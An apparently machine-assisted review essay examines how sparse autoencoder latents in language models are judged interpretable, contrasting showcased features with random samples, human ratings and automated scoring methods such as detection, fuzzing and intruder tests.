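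Steering tests a latent's label, and it is also a reason to display the latent. But a few successes are weak evidence of how often steering works, especially if the researcher can adjust the strength for each latent. Templeton and colleagues held their latent for internal conflict at twice its maximum activation, secrecy at five times, scam emails at ten times and one related to hatred and slurs at twenty times. If steering worked for only one latent in ten, a researcher who tried 30 would still expect about three good demonstrations. Readers who saw only those three could not tell this dictionary from one in which steering always worked.

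### The GPT-4 gallery

OpenAI displayed its 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary in an interactive viewer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 thinks in human-understandable concepts*, the examples included latents for human flaws, price increases, machine-learning training logs and algebraic rings, a type of mathematical structure. In *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, Willison noted that the viewer's homepage highlighted some interesting latents. He also quoted OpenAI's description of the dictionary's contents as "16 million oft-interpretable patterns".

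OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* invites readers to browse "many other interesting features" just before it describes the limitations. It reports that many latents were still difficult to interpret, either because they had no clear pattern or because they also fired on text unrelated to their apparent concept. OpenAI also said it had no good way to check whether interpretations were valid.

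The paper by Gao and colleagues relies much more on measurements than on displayed latents, but one of its measurements also selects the best latents. The team collected 61 yes-or-no tasks on properties such as a text's sentiment or language. For each task, they tried every latent as a detector and recorded the best one's score. A dictionary with millions of latents can do well on this test with only 61 good ones, or fewer if some serve for several tasks. The test is therefore a systematic way to check claims that a dictionary contains a latent for a given property.

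Gao and colleagues also looked at random activations. They quickly recognized patterns in many latents, but warned that such quick explanations could be too broad. They listed as a limitation that a large fraction of the random activations, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic", meaning that they did not fit a single concept well enough. This finding is more informative about the dictionary than the gallery is, because it does not depend on anyone choosing striking examples. It still doesn't establish what share of latents are bad, because the paper gives no figure for the fraction, and a latent with clean strong activations and messy weak ones would contribute to it.

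### Choosing whole cases

By 2025, Anthropic's researchers were displaying chains of latents that work together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Its 30 million latents stand in for the neurons in the model's MLP layers. They built a separate attribution graph for each prompt, showing how the active latents influence one another and the output. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas latents with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento".

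The team estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They displayed successes, which they described as existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". The estimate should not be read as a success rate on ordinary text, because the researchers chose the prompts, decided what counted as satisfying and said that the rate was difficult to quantify precisely.

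There is also selection within each graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion methods paper, explains that even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A program keeps the parts that most influence the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, while the graph explains about 20% less of the model's behavior. The researchers then group related latents by hand and name each group. In the Dallas example, one latent responds to text about Texas law and government, but the simplified diagram shows only "Texas".

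Lindsey and colleagues also say they concentrated on interesting parts of the computation. They call a large fraction of the latents active on a typical prompt "boring". In an addition problem, many of these simply represent that the text involves numbers, and many others make the model more likely to output a number. The model needs them to answer, but they don't explain how it finds the right sum. Somebody who knew the dictionary only from these case studies would underestimate how many of its latents are this routine.

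The rhyming couplet about the rabbit also came from this study. The team found latents for planned words in about half the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no latent for the planned word. The rabbit case is therefore good evidence that the model can plan a rhyme, but the one-half figure does not establish how often it does.

To avoid choosing cases by their steering results, the researchers settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, and they tried to run these validation experiments only after identifying a case of interest. Their choice was still biased toward cases that looked interesting and worked in the graph. But the successful interventions are better evidence than they would be if the team had tried interventions on many prompts and kept the ones that worked.

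### Abstracts and caveats

All of these teams stated the limits of their examples, and some of their opening claims were much broader.

| Report | Wording in the summary, abstract or introduction | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | "a large number of interpretable features" | The four they studied in detail were "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze" |
| Templeton and colleagues | "The resulting features are multilingual and multimodal" | The first four were not representative of the dictionaries |
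| Gao and colleagues | Measures of latent quality "all generally improve with autoencoder size" | A large fraction of random activations did not fit one concept well enough |
| Lindsey and colleagues | The model's "internal computations are highly abstract" | The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts |

Gao and colleagues' wording is consistent with their caveat, because a measure can improve with size and still be poor at the largest size. Bricken and colleagues' claim about a large number of latents doesn't rest on the four cherry-picked ones, since they separately rated a random sample.

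The Claude 3 Sonnet report is harder to defend, because "the resulting features" could mean some, most or all of the latents. The wording in its introduction, "Many features are multilingual", is more careful, but ten thousand multilingual latents would count as many and still be less than 0.1% of 12 million. The abstract warns that the set of latents is incomplete and that rigorous methods of evaluation are lacking, but it does not mention how the team found its examples. Readers would need to know that to avoid taking "the resulting features" as a description of the typical latent.

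Lindsey and colleagues put their caveat in the introduction, where readers are likely to see it. But they also write there that the model "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally. A set of chosen successes can't establish how often the model does this.

### The coffee feature that fired on coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested Anthropic's general claims that SAEs produce interpretable features and that these features can steer a model. They had no access to Claude's internals, so they used publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They reproduced basic feature extraction and steering, but the steering was fragile, and its results depended on the layer, strength and context. They also had difficulty distinguishing latents with similar themes and saw unusual activation patterns, such as the one in their title.

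The latent may have responded partly to spelling, since "coffee" and "coffins" share their first four letters. Whatever the cause, showing only its best coffee examples would have hidden its response to "coffins".

Ronge and colleagues count a latent as interpretable if it activates reliably when a concept is in the input and if manipulating it changes that concept in the output. Their disagreement with the showcase reports is mostly about reliability. A few well-tested latents can meet the standard while most of the dictionary does not. They conclude that SAEs give compelling demonstrations in selected cases but often lack the systematic reliability that safety-critical uses require.

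This is a weak objection to the existence claims. Llama 3.1 8B is a different model with different dictionaries, and Ronge and colleagues have to assume that models with similar tasks, data and designs develop similar features. Problems with a coffee latent in Llama don't undermine the tests of the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude. The coffee latent is also a showcased feature. It shows that a label that seems clear can be wrong in a strange way, but we can't tell from one example how often this happens.

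The objection is much stronger against anyone who wants to use latents without checking each one. The Anthropic teams conceded part of this in advance. Bricken and colleagues said, in a passage that Ronge and colleagues quote, that they did not believe their latents were completely monosemantic or that all of them were cleanly interpretable. Templeton and colleagues scored a random sample of features in addition to showcasing selected ones.

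Lindsey and colleagues defend case studies differently. They compare their method to a microscope, whose value ultimately depends on the discoveries it makes possible, and they consider qualitative investigations the best way to judge that value. This argument is convincing when the method is used for discovery, but it doesn't justify using the method to certify that a model is safe. They acknowledge this, warning of a "very significant likelihood" that their present method would miss the computation that matters for safety.

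Interpretability researchers made fun of their own displays in an April Fools' post. It presented invented latents, including one for events that *The Simpsons* had predicted and one whose activation levels could be decoded as Morse code, and claimed that puzzling latents often become interpretable once the display has been adjusted enough. The joke resembles a real report by Bricken and colleagues that some latents made no sense to them at first but became understandable on deeper inspection. That may well be true, since some concepts are hard to recognize from a few lines of text. But people who look long enough can also find patterns in noise, and researchers are likely to look longer at a latent they hope to publish than at one drawn at random.

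## Human ratings of randomly drawn features

Several teams have drawn latents at random and asked people to interpret them. In the studies that reported a success rate, raters could usually interpret between 60% and 97% of the latents in a sample. Most of these rates come from small language models and from raters who also wrote the paper, and they leave out latents that rarely or never fire. Other teams used human raters mainly to compare types of encoder.

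### A 14-point scale for a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues rated a random sample of latents from their main dictionary, mixed with neurons from the same layer. One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, did all the scoring blind. The sample came from 162 latents and neurons and consisted of 412 activation intervals, each a slice of the range between zero and the maximum activation. The rubric had six steps:

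1. Form an interpretation from the activating texts in all intervals and from the tokens the latent promotes.
2. Rate confidence in that interpretation from 0 to 3.
3. Rate how well the strongly activating tokens fit it, from 0 to 5.
4. Rate how well the promoted tokens fit it, from 0 to 3.
5. Add one point if some promoted tokens don't fit but have clearly different effect sizes from those that do.
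6. Rate how specific the interpretation is, from 0 to 3.

The maximum score is 14, because full marks in step 4 rule out the extra point in step 5. The median latent interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, which means Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The team considered scores above 8 "quite interpretable", though they called this judgment very subjective.

The contrast with neurons is convincing, because a rater who saw patterns everywhere would have found some in the neurons too. It is harder to estimate from the scores what fraction of latents are interpretable. A median of 12 means that at least half of the latent intervals passed the cutoff of 8, but that is a fraction of intervals rather than of latents. Each latent or neuron contributed about 2.5 intervals on average, all scored against the same interpretation, so 412 intervals carry less information than 412 separate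 latents would. Intervals near the top of a latent's range also fitted better than those near the bottom, so sampling the range evenly inflates the score of a latent whose firings are mostly weak.

The cutoff is also fairly lenient. A latent whose promoted tokens make no sense can still score 11, from 3 points for confidence, 5 for activating tokens and 3 for specificity. A latent with a very vague interpretation can also score 11 if it gets full marks for everything else.

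The sample excluded the dead and near-dead latents, which made up 11% of the dictionary. The team had the impression that almost none of the near-dead latents were interpretable, while almost all of the more active ones were. If the excluded latents count as failures, the rate for the whole dictionary is at most 89%.

### Counting passes

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Neel Nanda trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on a different one-layer model. Six of the first eight latents he examined seemed interpretable, including one for headlines in title case, one for phrases such as "and I" and one for the word "though". With only eight latents, the 95% Wilson interval for the interpretable share runs from 41% to 93%. Nanda acknowledged that this was not a rigorous study.

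All eight features came from the more active 40% of the dictionary. Nanda had excluded features that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, which did not seem interpretable. Counting them as failures would reduce the share judged interpretable from 75% to 30%. Most of them fired on between 3 and 10 tokens in 100,000, so the cutoff that Bricken and colleagues used, one token in a million, would not have excluded them.

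There is still a good case for leaving these latents out. Nearly all of them had almost the same encoder direction, so the dictionary contained something like one strange latent repeated almost 10,000 times. They also contributed very little to the reconstruction.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* has a much larger sample. Two of its authors examined 30 random alive latents from each of 14 dictionaries and rated them together. They applied fairly strict criteria, such as a clear pattern in all 20 top examples and throughout the weaker ones. Across the 12 dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, one per layer, the pass rate ranged from 60% to 97%. Overall, 288 of 360 latents passed, or 80%, with an interval of 76% to 84%. This figure weights every layer equally, although two of the dictionaries are twice as wide as the others. Counting those two double lowers the rate only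 to 79%.

For one layer of Google's Gemma-2B, 20 of 30 latents passed, compared with 25 of 30 for a two-layer model. This difference could easily be due to chance. The team also published the displays for its random GPT-2 latents, so anyone who suspects the raters were too generous can rate the same latents again.

Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet by hand, but they gave a qualitative verdict instead of a rate. Even a count would have let readers estimate the rate for a far larger model than any of those above. If 35 of the 50 latents had passed, for example, the 95% confidence interval would have been 56% to 81%.

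### Comparing encoder types

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether their new Gated encoder made latents easier or harder to interpret than the standard ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty. They trained both types on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Five people rated 150 Pythia latents and seven people rated 192 Gemma latents, half from each encoder type. The raters saw the latents in random order, without knowing which encoder, layer or part of the model they came from. The exception was the Gemma attention latents, which were rated separately because of a technical problem.

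Raters answered Yes, Maybe or No to whether some explanation accounted for each latent's behavior, especially on its strongest examples. The team scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0 and compared pairs of latents that had the same rater, model, layer and site but different encoders. Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. A difference of 0.13 is equivalent to moving 13 in every 100 latents up one step, for instance from Maybe to Yes. The one-sided test gave p = 0.060, so the team concluded only that Gated latents were at least comparable.

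Nearly all of the advantage came from the MLP outputs, where Gated latents scored 0.40 points higher (p = 0.003). The differences were 0.05 for attention outputs and −0.07 for the residual stream, both easily explained by chance. The MLP result remains significant after correcting for three tests, so it is worth repeating with more latents. But it gives no reason to expect Gated latents to be clearer in the residual stream, the part of the model that Templeton and colleagues used for Claude.

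*Jumping Ahead*, a later paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, compared three newer encoders, Gated, TopK and JumpReLU, on Gemma 2 9B. It used 81 dictionaries, one for each combination of the three encoders, three sites, three layers and three levels of sparsity, with L0 close to 20, 75 or 150. Five raters each judged one latent from every dictionary, for 405 ratings in total. They saw examples from the whole activation range and decided whether each latent was "mostly monosemantic", again answering Yes, Maybe or No. This was a harder test than the Gated study's, because a latent with clean top examples should now fail if its weaker examples are mixed.

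The three encoders received similar ratings, but with 135 ratings per encoder, the study could not have detected a small difference. At pass rates of around 70%, the margin of error on the gap between two encoders is about 11 points. The study left out the standard ReLU encoder, so it did not retest the Gated encoder's advantage on MLP outputs.

Together, the two studies are decent evidence that the newer encoders improve reconstruction without a large loss of interpretability. They are less helpful for judging a particular dictionary, because the second study has only five ratings for each, and even five passes out of five would give an interval of 57% to 100%.

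Dead latents also limit what ratings can show about a whole dictionary. In the Gated study, none of the Gated dictionaries trained at one site, the MLP output of layer 27 in Gemma-7B, had more than about 6% of its latents alive. Even a perfect score at that site would apply to only a small part of the dictionary.

### Random latents against selected ones

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) contains the most direct test of whether selected latents seem more interpretable than random ones. Crowdworkers rated the interpretability of latents from 0 to 100. Latents drawn uniformly at random averaged 52.8. The 30 latents with the largest estimated effects on matching a verb to its subject across a relative clause averaged 62.3, and the 30 with the largest estimated effects on a task based on short biographies averaged 81.5.

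Ranking these latents by their effect on a task, without selecting for interpretability, raised the average by between 9.5 and 28.7 points. This may be partly because a latent with a large effect on biographies has to respond to something biographies have in common, which gives a rater an obvious theme to find. Then choosing the most striking of the 30 for a figure would presumably widen the gap further.

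The average of 52.8 could come from half of the random latents scoring near 100 and half near 0, or from nearly all of them seeming somewhat interpretable, so it is not the share of latents that people could interpret. The crowdworkers, who had no stake in the result, rated the latents well above neurons, which agrees with the finding from Bricken and colleagues.

### The results together

The table lists results for random samples. The percentages have 95% Wilson intervals and apply only to the latents each team kept in its sample.

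| Source | Random sample | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, one-layer model | One author, blinded | Median of 12 out of 14 for latent intervals, 0 for neurons |
| Nanda | 8 latents, one-layer model | Nanda | 75% (41% to 93%) |
| *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* | 360 latents, GPT-2 Small | Two authors together | 80% (76% to 84%) |
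| Same paper | 30 latents, Gemma-2B | Two authors together | 67% (49% to 81%) |
| Same paper | 30 latents, two-layer model | Two authors together | 83% (66% to 93%) |
| Templeton and colleagues | 50 latents and 50 neurons, Claude 3 Sonnet | Manual inspection | Qualitative verdict |
| *Sparse Feature Circuits* | Latents drawn uniformly | Crowdworkers | Mean of 52.8 out of 100 |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues (Gated) | 342 latents, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B | 5 and 7 people, blinded | Gated 0.13 points above standard on a 2-point scale |
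| Rajamanoharan and colleagues (JumpReLU) | 405 ratings, Gemma 2 9B | 5 people, blinded | Gated, TopK and JumpReLU similar |

Averaging these percentages into a general rate would be a mistake because they come from different models and parts of models, and the raters applied different standards. The 80% for GPT-2 Small is by far the most precise estimate, but it describes attention outputs in a small model, while the best-known showcased features come from the residual stream of a large one.

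### How much depends on the raters and the question

Authors have an obvious interest in finding that their latents make sense. Blinding limits this bias well when comparing two encoders, because a generous rater will be generous to both and the difference will hardly change. It does much less to correct the overall rate. In the attention-output audit, there was no source to conceal from the raters, since every latent came from the authors' own dictionaries. Their high bar should have helped, but the pass rate still depends on how strictly two people applied it.

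Outside raters are not necessarily better, because a crowdworker may see only noise in a latent that follows a programming convention an interpretability researcher would recognize at once. A good compromise would be to use experts and mix in decoys, such as displays made from random directions, without telling them. Annotators in the older BERT study found patterns in most of the random directions they saw, so decoys would show how often a rater finds a pattern that isn't there. The neurons in the one-layer audit partly served this purpose.

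Raters also disagree with one another. In the Gated study, statistical tests gave weak evidence that some raters were more generous than others. Each latent had only one rater, so the study could not measure how often two raters would agree on the same latent. In the attention-output audit, two authors judged the features together, so their agreement can't be measured either.

*From Input to Output* (2026) measured agreement between raters by having two researchers independently rate the plausibility of written interpretations for the same 40 latents. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865 and were within one point of each other for 37 of the 40. This is encouraging, but judging somebody else's explanation is easier to standardize than deciding whether any explanation exists. Two raters can also agree that a wrong explanation is plausible.

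The way Maybe answers are counted can change a rate more than sampling error does. Suppose raters answer Yes for 50 latents out of 100, Maybe for 30 and No for 20. The rate is 50% if only Yes counts and 80% if Maybe counts too. If Yes scores 2, Maybe 1 and No 0, the average is 1.3, but a dictionary with 65 Yes answers and 35 No answers has the same average. An average is fine for comparing encoders, but a reader who wants to know what a random latent looks like needs the shares of Yes, Maybe and No answers.

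The most serious weakness is that the raters usually judged an explanation on the same examples that had suggested it. Under the 14-point rubric, Jermyn interpreted a latent from its activating texts and promoted tokens, then scored how well they fitted that interpretation. A latent can then pass with an explanation that would fail on new examples. Including weaker activations makes this less likely because the explanation has to cover more varied text, but it still doesn't test whether the latent stays inactive on text that doesn't fit the explanation.

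A stricter study would hide some of the text until the rater had written an explanation, then ask the rater to predict where the latent fires. *C²R* (2026) used a similar procedure with three recruited annotators and 30 latents from Gemma 2 2B. Each annotator made 450 predictions. The purpose was to check an automated judge, and the main result is that the judge agreed with the humans 97.3% of the time. This figure doesn't measure what share of latents are interpretable, because a judge and a human can agree perfectly while both predict a latent badly.

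Other recent papers also use people mainly to check automated methods, or replace them with language models. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) had humans check 102 text samples blind, but only for latents with an autointerp score of at least 0.9, so the latents were not a random draw from the whole dictionary. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) gives humans and language models tests that need no written label, such as spotting the text that does not belong among a latent's activating examples. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models did the blinded rating that people had done in earlier studies. They judged 25 latents per dictionary using only each latent's 15 strongest contexts, so the ratings are still biased toward top examples.

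## Automated scoring of large random samples

Human raters can score a few hundred latents at most, and they usually judge an explanation on the same examples used to write it. A language model can score thousands of latents and test each explanation on new texts. But the resulting autointerp score depends on the explanation and the scoring model as well as the latent.

### Four tests

In simulation, detection and fuzzing, one language model (the explainer) reads texts that activate a latent and writes a label for it. Another model (the judge) gets the label and some new texts, but not the latent's activations.

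In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions *â* and the true activations *a* over all tokens *t*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Simulation scoring compares only the pattern of predicted and true activations, so a judge that predicts every activation at half its true strength still scores a perfect 1. Researchers at OpenAI devised the test for neurons in 2023. It is expensive because the judge has to predict an activation for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* estimated that simulating 100,000 latents with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $18,700, compared with $588 for detection.

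In detection, the judge reads whole texts and predicts which ones activate the latent, without having to find the token responsible. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the label. The marks are on the tokens where the latent fired in some texts and on the wrong tokens in others.

A label can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. The same paper describes a latent in Gemma 2 9B whose label refers to verbs that connect a subject to further details, often in formal or descriptive writing. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge recognized verbs such as "is needed" when they were marked. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because it included too little about the contexts in which the latent fires.

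Intruder detection needs no label, so a badly written label can't lower a latent's score. In the version from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, the judge sees five short texts, four that activate the latent and one that does not, and picks the odd one out. The four come from the same decile of the latent's activations and have their activating tokens marked. The intruder has a similar number of random tokens marked. A judge that guesses at random is right 20% of the time.

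### A detection score in numbers

The research group EleutherAI used 50 activating texts per latent in an early version of detection, five from each decile, and 20 random texts on which the latent was off. Suppose a judge receives such a set for the invented latent that fires on the word "conductor", with the label "orchestral conductors". It accepts the 32 activating texts that concern orchestras and rejects the 18 about trains and electricity. It also correctly rejects 19 of the 20 non-activating texts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

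$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{32}{50}+\frac{19}{20}\right) = \frac{0.64+0.95}{2} \approx 0.80$$

Plain accuracy would be 51 out of 70, or 73%. But a judge that accepted every text would have a plain accuracy of 71%, because most of the texts are activating. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

A score of 0.80 is too high for a label that is wrong for more than a third of the latent's firings. The non-activating texts are easy to reject because random texts almost never mention orchestral conductors. If all 20 were instead about somebody called "the maestro", the judge might reject only one of them, and the score would fall to 0.35. The simpler label "the word 'conductor'" would score close to 1 with either set of non-activating texts.

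### From scores to a rate

Templeton and colleagues used automated scoring to compare 100 random features from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote the labels and predicted activations on texts it had not seen. The features were "significantly more interpretable on average". They were also more specific than neurons from the previous layer on the team's 0-to-3 rubric. Both results only compare features with neurons. The team set no pass mark and did not report what share of the features was interpretable, so features could score higher than neurons on average even if a large minority of them made no sense.

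*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* comes closer to giving a rate, because it reports the spread of scores. The team labeled millions of latents, but its main experiments scored samples of a few hundred. The team tested each label on 100 activating texts, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones. This design leaves out the rarest latents, those that fire on fewer than 100 texts. Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the labels and judged them.

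| What the team scored | Median detection score | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, dictionary of 131,000 latents | 0.74 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active neurons on each token | 0.59 | 0.53 to 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dictionary of 262,000 latents | 0.83 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 most active neurons on each token | 0.53 | 0.50 to 0.59 |
| Random labels | 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.58 |

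Applying a cut-off to these scores gives the share of latents that pass. For the Gemma dictionary, 75% of latents pass at 0.63, 50% at 0.74 and 25% at 0.85. A cut-off of 0.58 would be too low, because a quarter of random labels reach it. The latents clearly score higher than neurons overall, but the bottom quarter of the Gemma latents scored no better than the top quarter of the neurons. Heap (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, adds that high average scores do not guarantee that an SAE has recovered features the model learned.

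A latent can score better than chance and still score poorly. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave the intruder test to 141 latents from a protein-structure model, with a median of 42 trials each. Under the weaker of its two standards, 61 latents (43%) passed by scoring significantly above the 20% expected from guessing, which takes 14 correct answers in 42 trials. The paper's own results use a stricter standard of 50% accuracy, or 21 correct answers, so the pass rate under that standard can't be higher than 43%. Both rates cover only latents that fire moderately often, which the team chose after finding that almost none of the latents in a more frequent group were clearly interpretable.

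A low score doesn't prove that a latent is meaningless. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a latent with a detection score of 0.6 that makes the model write words associated with reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, so a test based on those texts misses what it does. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores were slightly easier to explain by their effects on the output than latents with high scores.

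### Human and model accuracy at finding intruders

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* tested 56 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. The paper's authors served as the human judges. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time when the activating texts came from the highest deciles. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and under 30% on one in seven.

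The 95% Wilson interval for the share of latents scoring above 80% is about 23% to 47%. Each latent's score is also uncertain, because a person saw only about 10 to 20 sets of texts for it. With 15 sets, a latent whose intruder people could find 70% of the time would still score above 80% in about one test in eight.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test with 50 sets per latent. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, so it is a good substitute for people for ranking latents. It is less reliable for estimating the share of latents that pass a cut-off, because it tended to score latents lower than people did, so fewer would usually pass. Two people's scores on a separate group of 40 latents had a correlation of 0.87, though they saw only three to five sets per latent.

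The study also tested whether latents mean the same thing at every activation strength. This time all five texts activated the latent, but one came from a different activation decile than the other four. When four came from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time, compared with about 20% expected by chance. A latent that passes on its strongest texts may therefore respond to something broader or different when it fires weakly.

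Papers from 2026 use newer judges, mainly to compare training methods. *C²R* sampled 128 latents per dictionary and scored them with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, then again with the stronger GPT-5. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the training method. GPT-5-mini's correlation with human answers was lower, at 0.74, although it matched them 97.3% of the time. That match rate may be high just because most of the answers are easy.

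*DLM-Scope* (2026) drew larger samples, up to 1,000 latents per dictionary, but used an older and smaller judge, GPT-4o mini. It also filtered out latents with fewer than about 15 activations in 5 million tokens. A sample of 1,000 latents reduces the margin of sampling error to about 3 percentage points, but it doesn't reduce any bias in the judge.

### Interpretable latents that fail to fire

The four tests start mainly from texts on which a latent fires, so they say little about its sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues had found sensitivity difficult to measure because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* found a way to test it on thousands of latents:

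1. Collect 15 snippets that activate the latent, ten of them from its strongest activations, with ten tokens of context on each side.
2. Have GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts with whatever the snippets have in common.
3. Run the new texts through the language model and the SAE.
4. Record the share of the new texts on which the latent fires.

The team left out written labels because, in early trials, adding them made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. The labels were apparently too general.

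The main sample was 10,000 latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The team excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating snippets in 2 million tokens and those that stayed off on more than 10% of their own shortened snippets. This left 2,061 latents, about a fifth of the sample. Of these, 1,347 (65%) had an autointerp score of at least 0.9, which is encouraging but applies only to the latents that remained.

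Among the 1,347 high-scoring latents, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (1.7%) on at most a fifth. Eight never fired. For three of those eight, the cause may be the new texts, which began immediately with the words meant to trigger the latent. The estimates are also rough because each latent was tested on only ten texts. A latent with a true firing rate of 70% on such texts has about a 15% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten.

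Still, most of the failures seem to come from the latents. Human raters read 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latent, mixed with genuine activating texts and unrelated ones. They judged 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the genuine ones indistinguishable from the latent's examples, and called only one failed text unrelated.

Sensitivity averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, but 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The decline in Gemma Scope remained after the team adjusted for how often latents fire, and sensitivity also fell with width in all seven types of SAE the team tested on smaller dictionaries. One likely cause is absorption, in which a general latent stays off because a more specific one fires instead. For example, a latent for mathematics may not fire on texts about algebra if the dictionary also has an algebra latent.

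The filters removed 51% of the latents sampled from the narrower dictionaries and 79% of those from the widest. The averages therefore cover about half of the first group and a fifth of the second, and they exclude the rarest latents. The decline persisted when the team varied how many of its own snippets a latent had to fire on.

A latent can have high sensitivity in this test without covering the concept a person would name. If GPT-4.1-mini imitated the snippets for the invented "conductor" latent, nearly all of its texts would contain that word, and the latent would fire on most of them, even though it misses three quarters of the references to orchestral conductors.

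### What moves a score

#### Labels and judges

The texts shown to the explainer affect the label. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, labels from the strongest examples had a median detection score of 0.72, compared with 0.74 for labels from the whole activation range. Scores for individual latents differed much more between the two methods. For one latent, the strongest examples gave a label about buffers that separate or protect things. Examples from the whole range gave a broader label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another, the strongest examples gave a clear label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while examples from the whole range gave a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

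A weak explainer or judge makes a dictionary look worse. The median fuzzing score was 0.70 with labels from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.76 with labels from the 70B model. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from a human both scored 0.75, so the benefit of a better explainer seems to level off. With the labels held fixed, the median was again 0.70 when the 8B model was the judge, and 0.76 when the judge was the 70B model or Claude.

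#### Clues in the test items

The way a program builds the test can reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 Small latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries. The non-activating texts had 3.6 marked tokens on average, and the activating ones had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the non-activating texts, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the label or the content of the text, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the labels.

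This makes the level of a fuzzing score hard to interpret, but it doesn't mean that the judges were counting marks. When Chen gave both kinds of text similar marks, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of the one original judge Chen could rerun hardly changed. Chen found no evidence that published rankings of features or dictionaries were wrong.

Simulation can have a similar problem. On Neuronpedia's short snippets, 91% of activating examples peaked at the middle token, so always predicting a peak there gave an average correlation of 0.73.

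#### The texts that happen to be drawn

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how well individual latents keep their scores when one part of the procedure changes. They used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. It is 1 if every latent keeps its score and near 0 if the scores say almost nothing lasting about individual latents.

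For detection on the small model Pythia-160M, the figure was 0.82 when only the wording of the label changed and 0.75 when the explainer changed. It fell to 0.18 with a new random draw of example texts and to 0.15 with a new corpus. Detection was still the most stable test overall, and fuzzing stayed below 0.35 under every change on both models studied. Some of the variation between corpora may be genuine, since a latent for computer code would rarely activate on Wikipedia, but that can't explain the variation between random draws from the same corpus.

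Average scores were much steadier. Mean detection scores on Pythia-160M ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora, because errors on individual latents largely cancel out in an average. They don't necessarily cancel out in the share of latents that score above the cut-off. If most latents truly score just below the cut-off, random errors will lift more latents over it than they push under it, so the measured share will be too high. If most truly score just above it, the measured share will be too low.

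Noise also affects the choice of features for display when that choice is based on scores. For detection and simulation, the ten highest-scoring latents on one random draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Luck would therefore play a large part in which latents appeared in a gallery of the top ten from a single draw.

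## Control experiments with random models and untrained dictionaries

Some of the latents that pass an interpretability test might have passed even if the language model had learned nothing, because text itself has patterns. For example, a latent that fires whenever the word "vegetables" appears is easy to label, and an SAE can learn one from any model that gives each token a consistent vector. To find out how much this matters, researchers have repeated the usual tests after replacing learned weights in the language model or the dictionary with random numbers.

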